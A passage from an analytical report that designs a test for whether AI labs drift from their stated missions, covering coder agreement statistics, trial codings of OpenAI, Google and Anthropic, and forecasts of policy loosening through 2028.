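pₑ = (6 × 6 + 6 × 7 + 3 × 2) ÷ 225 = 0.37

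κ = (0.80 − 0.37) ÷ (1 − 0.37) = 0.68

*Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a statistical comment on a laboratory test for kidney disease, describes a strict scale for kappa on which 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate agreement and 0.80 to 0.90 is strong. A reasonable minimum for the drift test is a kappa of 0.60 together with 80 per cent agreement. This is demanding for the field. Wang and colleagues described their 75.6 per cent as "substantial agreement", but if both scorers awarded points about 53 per cent of the time, the rate in the final scores, their kappa was only about 0.51.

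Kappa can also make coders look worse than they are when nearly all the codes are the same, as they may be after only two years. Suppose both coders mark the same 13 of 15 items "unchanged" but disagree on the other two, each marking one "away" and the other "unchanged". They agree on 87 per cent of the codes, but kappa is −0.07. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people rating medical records reached 97 per cent agreement on one item, but kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.027.

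Coders should therefore publish both figures, as *Assessing human–nature connection*, a study of a tool for auditing wetlands, does for the same reason. If nearly all the codes are the same, the percentage is the better guide. A third person can settle disagreements, but the coders should report a lab's result as disputed if it depends on how a disagreement is settled. With only 15 codes, one more disagreement lowers the percentage by about seven points, so neither figure is precise.

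### Trying the test on past periods

The table shows the rules applied to three periods from earlier sections. The rules were written with these periods in mind, so a good fit would show only that people could apply them, not that they are right.

| Dimension | Google, June 2018 to 2025 | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | Anthropic, end of 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Unchanged | Away or unchanged | Towards or unchanged |
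| Rules of use | Away | Away | Away |
| Money | Unchanged | Away | Towards or unchanged |
| People and research | Unknown | Away or unknown | Unknown |
| Costly actions | Away or unchanged | Away or unchanged | Towards |
| Test for drift | Not met | Met if any disputed code is "away" | Not met |

OpenAI comes closest to a clear finding of drift, because it lifted its ban on military use and gave up the cap on investors' profits. Coders could disagree about the other three dimensions. On stated purpose, one coder might accept the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety as an equal replacement for the promises OpenAI deleted. On people and research, they would have to decide whether closing the superalignment team reduced safety work or only moved it. They could also differ over whether OpenAI had already broken its costly pledge of computing power, which runs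 until July 2027. OpenAI avoids a finding of drift only if coders decide all three in its favour. Nearly all these changes came in 2024 and 2025, so a two-year window would have produced the same codes.

Google made the clearest departure from a specific promise when it dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance, yet this changes only one code for certain. Its known military income was tiny compared with its total revenue, and nobody has comparable figures for its safety staff or testing time in 2018. One coder might say that Google gave up a costly commitment in 2025, when rivals were already taking military work, while another might answer that no particular contract was at stake. Google's total stays below three either way. Because a total can hide a serious broken promise, coders should list every broken promise beside it. The result also depends on the starting date. Google had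 not yet published any limits on military AI in January 2018, so a trial starting then would find no loss.

Anthropic moved away from its mission on rules of use when it made exceptions for government agencies and dropped its pledge to pause. On costly actions, it moved towards its mission by refusing the Pentagon's terms and delaying its next model by six weeks. In April 2026 it also restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's capabilities, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Even if coders count the dropped pledge as a broken costly commitment, Anthropic kept more such commitments than it abandoned.

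Coders would disagree about Anthropic's purpose and money. Its trust has gained seats since 2023 and now elects four of seven directors, though in thezvi's reading the founders and employees can still overrule it. The shares set aside for public benefit belong to a subsidiary that Anthropic wholly owns, so a sceptic could say that the company still controls them.

The trial favours Anthropic in two ways. It counts all the policies Anthropic loosened as one dimension, however many there were, and it covers three years for Anthropic but seven for OpenAI. Anthropic also started as a company with investors, so it had less room to drift on money than OpenAI, which started as a charity.

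### Are the weights arbitrary?

Dividing the evidence into five dimensions and counting them equally are both partly arbitrary choices. Grimes and colleagues distinguish core changes from peripheral ones and count the way an organisation attracts resources as core, which suggests giving money more weight than research.

The best answer is to check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. If money counted double in the trial, OpenAI would meet the test without any of the disputed codes, and the other two labs still would not meet it. If the test required moves away on only two dimensions, including one of the three conduct dimensions, OpenAI would again meet it outright. Google would meet it only if coders resolved the dispute over costly actions to Google's disadvantage, and Anthropic would still not meet it. If the test required moves away on four dimensions, OpenAI's result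 would depend on two of its three disputed codes. Coders should publish the results of these variations for 2028 as well. They should also vary the thresholds of 25 per cent and 1 per cent, for example by trying 15 and 35 per cent in place of 25.

### Will labs manage to the measure?

Labs will probably try to manipulate the test if enough people pay attention to the result. A lab could give "safety" titles to existing engineers, or loosen a rule in the last days of December 2026 so that the weaker version becomes the baseline. The people coding the records can guard against the first by fixing the definition of safety work in advance, and against the second by also saving the texts in force on 30 September 2026 and reporting every later change.

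After the window closes, coders could also choose at random which model releases to examine in detail, so that a lab could not prepare only the ones it expected them to study. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. This would leave labs less room to choose convenient evidence later.

Some attempts to improve a score are welcome. If a lab gives outside testers 30 days with a model instead of 10, the testers gain 20 days whatever the lab's motive. Such attempts do harm when they raise the number without improving the testing, for instance by giving testers 30 days with a restricted version of the model. Actions that require the lab to give something up are harder to fake, although the lab might exaggerate the value of what it lost.

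### Would necessary adaptation count as drift?

The same act can look like a betrayal or a sensible response. Grimes and colleagues describe how Disney drew criticism in the early 1980s for an adult-themed film that many people thought unsuitable for a family company. Disney later released a PG-13 film under its family banner, and industry experts saw this as recognising changes in culture and the market.

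To allow for adaptation, coders can check every apparent move away from a commitment against the opening section's three conditions: a real change, a response announced in advance, and the rest of the commitment kept. If a move meets all three, they record it as "unchanged, adapted". Google's decision to drop its surveillance pledge and Anthropic's to drop its pledge to pause would not qualify, because the competition each company cited had not clearly forced its decision.

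A change can be necessary for a company's survival without serving its mission. thezvi reads Anthropic's share filing as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. If Anthropic tried to keep up by cutting human review of that work below the level it had promised, coders should record a move away from its safety commitment, even if the company would otherwise have failed. They can describe the pressure beside the code and let readers decide how much to blame the company.

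This standard is hard on a lab that faces a danger nobody foresaw in 2026, because it can't have said in advance how it would respond. Coders could waive that condition if the lab explains the change publicly before making it and sets a date to review it.

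## How would a forecaster estimate the probability of drift by the end of 2028?

A forecaster would write questions that can be clearly settled, count how often similar changes have happened before, and adjust for what is different about 2027 and 2028. On the assumptions used here, a lab has roughly a 20 to 40 per cent chance of loosening a published restriction on military use. Its chance of meeting the full drift test is between 5 and 35 per cent, depending on the lab. These ranges are illustrative and rest on a handful of events, and another forecaster could reasonably arrive at estimates outside them.

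### Questions that someone can settle

All three questions cover 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, and a forecaster answers them separately for each lab.

| Question | Counts as yes | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Military rules: will the lab loosen a published restriction on military use that was in force on 31 December 2026? | A published text permits a use that the old text forbade, including through exceptions for some agencies, and is still in force on 31 December 2028 | A new contract within the old rules, a leaked draft, or new wording with the same effect |
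| Safety framework: will the lab weaken a commitment in its safety framework? | The lab removes a required test, safeguard, report or delay, or adds an exception to one, without an equally strict replacement | A commitment that ends on a date set in advance |
| Full test: will the lab meet the drift test? | The lab meets the decision rule set out in the previous section | A mixed result or insufficient evidence |

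The forecaster also needs to define "published". The two limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon were contract terms, but Dario Amodei also set them out in public. It seems sensible to count a dated public statement by a chief executive as published, because otherwise Anthropic could drop its best-known restrictions without affecting the answer.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, show how much the exact wording of a question's rules matters. Under the rules of Polymarket's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?*, a court ruling against Anthropic's supply chain risk designation did not count as a deal unless it came with a new or restored contract. The rules of Polymarket's *Anthropic's supply chain risk designation removed by* referred to a single designation, but the defence secretary had made two under different laws. When Judge Lin struck down one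 of them in August 2026 and the other remained, the question no longer had a clear answer.

### A starting rate for military rules

Three changes from 2023 to 2026 fit the military-rules question. OpenAI removed its blanket ban in January 2024, Anthropic made exceptions for selected agencies in June 2024, and Google dropped its pledges in February 2025. Three labs observed for four years each give 12 lab-years, so the rate is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 changes per lab per year.

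The simplest way to turn a rate into a probability is to assume that it stays constant:

P = 1 − exp(−r × t)

P is the probability of at least one change, r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years. The probability of no change is exp(−r × t), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −r × t. For one lab over two years, r × t is 0.5, so P is 1 − 0.61, or 39 per cent. Three labs over two years give six lab-years, so r × t is 1.5 and the probability that at least one lab changes is 78 per cent, if the labs act independently.

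The estimate depends on seemingly minor choices about what counts as drift and when to start counting. A strict reader might leave out Anthropic's exceptions, because its general policy stayed in place. Starting the count in 2023 leaves out four and a half years, from June 2018, in which Google kept its pledges.

| Count | Changes | Lab-years | One lab | At least one of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
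| All three changes, 2023–2026 | 3 | 12 | 39% | 78% |
| Without Anthropic's exceptions | 2 | 12 | 28% | 63% |
| All three changes, with Google's record from June 2018 | 3 | 16.5 | 30% | 66% |

Chance adds even more uncertainty to the estimate than these choices do. With three events in 12 lab-years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.73 events a year. For one lab over two years, that means the probability of at least one event is between 10 and 77 per cent.

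### Allowing for few data

A second formula allows for not knowing the rate:

P = 1 − ((b + T) ÷ (b + T + t))^(a + n)

The number of changes observed, *n*, is 3, and the lab-years of observation, *T*, are 12. The future exposure, *t*, is two lab-years for one lab and six for all three. The forecaster expresses their belief before counting as imaginary data, where *a* is the number of changes and *b* is the number of lab-years. Someone who expected a lab to loosen such a rule about once in five years could set *a* to 1 and *b* to 5. Because these numbers are small, the real record counts for more than the initial belief.

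For one lab:

P = 1 − (17 ÷ 19)⁴ = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

For at least one of three:

P = 1 − (17 ÷ 23)⁴ = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

Both results are lower than the 39 and 78 per cent from the constant-rate formula, partly because the initial belief was lower than the observed rate, and partly because both results are averages over many possible rates, including low ones at which none of the labs would change anything.

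Neither formula accounts for a lab running out of restrictions to drop. Google has had no list of forbidden uses since 2025, so it has fewer restrictions left to drop than it had in 2018, which is a reason to give it a below-average probability of drift. OpenAI still publishes a ban on using its models to develop weapons, so it has more left to drop.

### Why the labs are not independent

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their military rules within about 13 months. They faced the same government, rivals and argument about competition with China, though the timing could have been a coincidence. One lab's decision can also directly influence another's, as GovAI feared would happen when Anthropic revised its safety policy.

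Suppose that pressure on the whole industry is equally likely to be high or low in 2027 and 2028. Each lab has a 60 per cent chance of loosening a rule under high pressure and a 12 per cent chance under low pressure. Each lab's average chance is still 36 per cent, but the combined probabilities change.

| Outcome | Independent labs | Labs under shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three loosens a rule | 74% | 63% |
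| All three loosen a rule | 5% | 11% |

Shared pressure makes the three labs more likely to change their rules together. A forecaster who multiplied separate probabilities would therefore overestimate the chance that at least one lab changes its rules and underestimate the chance that all three do. One lab's change can also make the others less likely to follow, because once one lab has agreed to a use, the Pentagon may have less need to press the others for it.

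### Safety frameworks and the problem of definition

Anthropic's policy revisions are the easiest to count because the policy lists them. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) starts on 19 September 2023, so a forecaster will have 3.28 years of observation by the end of 2026. The version numbers imply eight revisions by July 2026, from 2.0 to 3.4.

| What counts as weakening | Events | Constant-rate probability for 2027–2028 |
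|---|---|---|
| Any revision | 8 | 99% |
| Each revision known to have loosened something (March 2025, May 2025, February 2026) | 3 | 84% |
| Only dropping the pledge to pause | 1 | 46% |

The top row is useless, because a revision may tighten a policy or correct a typing error. Choosing between the other rows is harder. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the 2026 revision, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically said it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. On that view, Anthropic used a right it had reserved, so the answer to whether it "broke" the policy would be no, while the answer to whether it "weakened" the policy would be yes.

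*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises Anthropic for dropping its promise to define the tests for each safety level in advance. A company spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", noting that the board has to approve changes. Board approval shows that a change was deliberate, but it doesn't make the remaining commitment any stronger, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

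New laws affect this question more than they affect military rules. California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and explain material changes to it, which makes a quiet revision riskier. The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models but exempts systems used only for military purposes. These laws may stop a lab from going below a legal minimum, but they may also encourage it to cut its voluntary promises back to that minimum. A forecaster should therefore lower the estimate only a little.

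### From a rule change to the full test

A lab can be very likely to change its rules of use and still be unlikely to meet the full test, because those rules are only one of five dimensions. Suppose a lab has an 80 per cent chance of moving away from its mission on rules of use, since loosening either a military rule or a safety framework would be enough. If each of the other four dimensions has an independent 25 per cent chance of moving away, the lab has only a 22 per cent chance of moving away on at least three dimensions. Moves towards the mission would further reduce its chance of meeting the test, because a lab with two such moves can't meet it.

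Earlier periods provide a rough check. The previous section applied the test to about 17 lab-years and found zero or one case of drift, since Google and Anthropic did not meet the test and OpenAI met it only on some readings. With an initial belief of one case in ten lab-years, the formula for few data gives one lab a 7 per cent probability of drift over two years if OpenAI's case doesn't count, and 13 per cent if it does. The formula fits badly here because drift on three dimensions builds up over time rather than happening on a particular day.

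The two methods put the probability of drift at about 7 to 22 per cent. OpenAI belongs near the top of that range because it came closest to drift in the past and may sell shares to the public during the test window. Google DeepMind belongs near the bottom, partly because outsiders know so little about its staffing and costly decisions that "insufficient evidence" is a likely result.

### Adjusting for known conditions

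The court case matters most to Anthropic's answer on military rules. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling that upheld its exclusion from Pentagon work. Morse expects the court to agree, but his three precedents are all cases in which it stepped in, and estimating a rate also requires the cases in which it didn't. In one such case, on 2 December, the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the Trump administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*). A 35 per cent chance of a rehearing and a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic then wins would give it about a 20 per cent chance of ending the exclusion in court.

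Congress could also reduce the pressure by writing limits into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A Senate committee approved the bill in June, but the full Senate had not taken it up by mid-November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the bill expires if Congress doesn't finish it by 3 January 2027. Work would then restart under Democratic committee leaders, since Democrats won both chambers in November. They may favour such a provision, but a president can veto the bill that contains it. The tree below gives a law of this kind a 30 per cent chance and treats it as independent of the court case.

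| Does a court end the exclusion? | Does a law require human control of lethal force? | Probability of this branch | Chance that Anthropic loosens a military rule | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 30% | 0.168 |
| No | Yes | 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 | 20% | 0.048 |
| Yes | No | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 20% | 0.028 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 10% | 0.006 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.25 |

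The total is 25 per cent, below the 36 per cent for an average lab. All four conditional chances are judgements, and they start below the average because Anthropic has already kept two restrictions under heavy pressure. Even the last branch has some chance of drift, because if a law required human control of weapons, Anthropic might decide it no longer needed its own rule.

The tree covers only the case in which a court ends the exclusion. The Pentagon could also lift it in a settlement, but if Anthropic gave up a restriction to get one, the settlement would itself be the event the forecaster is trying to predict.

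Share listings matter more to the full test. Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026) reported on 25 November that traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, saw a 28 per cent chance of OpenAI announcing a listing by June 2027, down from above 50 per cent at the start of the month, and a 50 per cent chance by October. If the rate implied by the October figure continued, the chance by the end of 2028 would be about 80 per cent. Preparing for a listing gives OpenAI reasons to put revenue first, and new shares would dilute the stake reserved for public benefit, though a listing isn't itself drift. Anthropic has already listed, and its shares closed below the offer price within a week. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money for computing power.

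Further serious incidents are so likely that predicting them adds little. Even at two a year, the constant-rate formula gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one during the test window. The labs' responses will be more informative. A lab might stop work for longer than it needs to, as OpenAI did in September 2026, or it might change its safety rules because they are inconvenient.

The present US presidential term ends on 20 January 2029, 20 days after the test window closes. A forecaster therefore shouldn't count on a new president to lift the exclusion in time, although a new defence secretary might lift it. The election could still affect the labs, since a company that expects a friendlier government in 2029 has a reason to hold out through 2028.

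The new Congress may also change how much outsiders learn. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said he wants to examine contracts awarded to private companies. If his committee publishes contract terms, coders will detect more of the changes at the labs. The forecast of recorded drift would then rise even if the labs behaved as expected.

### Updating on new evidence

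On 3 December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo to treat "time-discounted revenue" as the company's "north star", replacing the number of weekly users (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). This measure counts money expected later as worth less than money now. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that Brockman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build for customers who can pay before it can offer a new ability to everyone. If the same spending would bring more users in one region and more expected revenue in another, the company should favour the region with more expected revenue. He also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission", and said that the free version of ChatGPT would stay.

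A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this should matter:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if OpenAI is going to meet the drift test, divided by the probability of seeing it if OpenAI isn't. A company that plans to list and has missed its sales targets might well send this memo in either case. Suppose the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, so the ratio is 1.5. If the forecaster had put OpenAI's chance of meeting the test at 20 per cent before the memo, the old odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or 27 per cent.

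A ratio of 3 would give 43 per cent, which seems too high for a memo that changes a business measure without withdrawing any promise. If the forecaster reached 20 per cent partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public, a ratio nearer 1 is better, to avoid counting the same fact twice. The memo also predates the test window, so it can help predict OpenAI's conduct in that window but can't count as part of it.

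### What existing forecasts cover

No prediction market or published scenario appears to cover whether an AI lab will drift from its mission by the end of 2028. The closest forecasts concern the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and their deadlines passed in 2026.

Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* let people bet play money on about 20 possible outcomes before 1 July 2026. In early March, traders put an 8 per cent chance on Anthropic voluntarily giving the government unfettered access and a 6 per cent chance on it removing its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance for the Pentagon. On 18 May, Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed Polymarket, where people bet real money, at a 23 per cent chance of a deal by the end of June. Orrery found no recent trades, so that price may reflect only one person's opinion.

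*Anthropic vs USG what will happen by May 1st*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons for its predictions. It considers the two designations separately and describes Anthropic's arguments in the California case as strong, and the judge later agreed with those arguments. But its predictions look only weeks ahead and cover what the government and courts would do to Anthropic, not whether Anthropic would keep its promises.

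In other markets, traders bet on what Anthropic would be worth when it listed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that the expected value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation, then recovered within days. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion. The traders may have been right that the designation would do little harm, but they underestimated the company's value by a factor of nearly three, less than nine months ahead. Any forecast about these companies in 2028 should allow for errors of that size.

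None of these prices can substitute for a two-year forecast. An 8 per cent chance that Anthropic would give in over four months would become about 39 per cent over two years if the rate stayed constant, but those four months were the most heated of the dispute, and there is no reason to think the rate would last.

### Newsworthy events and shifting definitions

The military-rules count depends on changes that journalists noticed. A lab rarely makes the news for keeping a restriction another year or tightening a minor rule, so someone who starts from headlines will count the changes more carefully than the years without one. Small retreats can escape notice too, so the bias can go in either direction. A forecaster can correct for this by comparing archived copies of every lab's policies at fixed dates, such as the last day of each quarter, and counting all the changes.

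Definitions can also change after people have made their forecasts. On the Manifold market, traders argued about whether the Pentagon had "declared" Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the defence secretary announced it or only once the legal steps were complete. One trader thought the option had paid out too early. The creator of another market on Manifold (2026) had to explain after trading began that a rival's model counted as deployed on classified networks only if people could use it there. Such clarifications are often sensible, but they change what earlier forecasters were predicting. Whoever settles the drift questions should publish a few worked examples before 2027 begins and shouldn't bet on the result.

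### Illustrative ranges and signs to watch in 2027

| Question | One lab | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| Loosens a published military rule | 20–40% (Anthropic about 25%) | 50–75% |
| Weakens a safety framework commitment | 45–85% for Anthropic | 60–95% |
| Meets the full drift test | 15–35% for OpenAI, 5–20% for Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 20–50% |

These ranges combine the calculations above with judgement, and they aren't statistical confidence intervals. The framework range is wide mainly because people disagree about what counts as weakening. The range for the full test is wide because nobody has applied it to a complete set of past cases.

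The tree shows how far some news should move the estimated probability of drift in Anthropic's military rules. If the full D.C. Circuit refuses to rehear the case, the estimate rises only from 25 to 27 per cent, because forecasters already expect a refusal. If the court agrees, the estimate falls to about 21 per cent, and to 17 per cent if Anthropic then wins. A law requiring human control of lethal force would lower the original estimate from 25 to 18 per cent.

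A new military customer could raise the estimates for all three labs. The Pentagon plans to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and to choose a leader for the president to nominate by early January, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command would probably want software for weapons that act with little supervision. If a lab agreed to supply that software and rewrote its rules on weapons at the same time, that would settle the military-rules question. A contract limited to logistics should barely change the forecast.

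The most useful document for a forecast about OpenAI would be a prospectus. If it showed that new investors could weaken the Foundation's power over the board, a forecaster should raise the probability of meeting the full test well above 27 per cent. More evidence could come in July 2027, when the company's pledge of computing power for alignment research ends. Figures showing that it kept the pledge would be good evidence of restraint. A lack of published figures would be weaker evidence against restraint, since companies have other reasons to keep them private.

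### Scoring the forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster should do better than that on average.

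Three prices from the Pentagon dispute show how it works.

| Forecast | Price | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives the government unfettered access by 1 July 2026 (Manifold, early March) | 8% | No | 0.006 |
| A court grants an injunction against the designation (Manifold, early March) | 76% | Yes | 0.058 |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon reach a deal by the end of June 2026 (Polymarket, 18 May) | 23% | No | 0.053 |
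| Average | | | 0.039 |

The average looks excellent, but three forecasts about one dispute, chosen because their outcomes are clear, don't show that these markets are reliable.

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks OpenAI has a 30 per cent chance of meeting the test. If she reports 30 per cent, her expected score is 0.30 × 0.70² + 0.70 × 0.30² = 0.21. If she reports 10 per cent to sound more certain, her expected score rises to 0.25, which is worse.

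Three questions about three labs will produce at most nine outcomes, and the labs influence each other, so a forecaster's good or bad score could be luck. Forecasters can learn more by adding questions that close sooner, such as whether a named lab will loosen a military rule in the first half of 2027. They should also save each forecast with its date. Otherwise someone who moved to 95 per cent the day before a lab announced its decision would look better than someone who had said 70 per cent for a year. If coders report "insufficient evidence" on the full test, the question resolves as no under the wording used here, so forecasters should allow for the chance that secrecy will hide the evidence.
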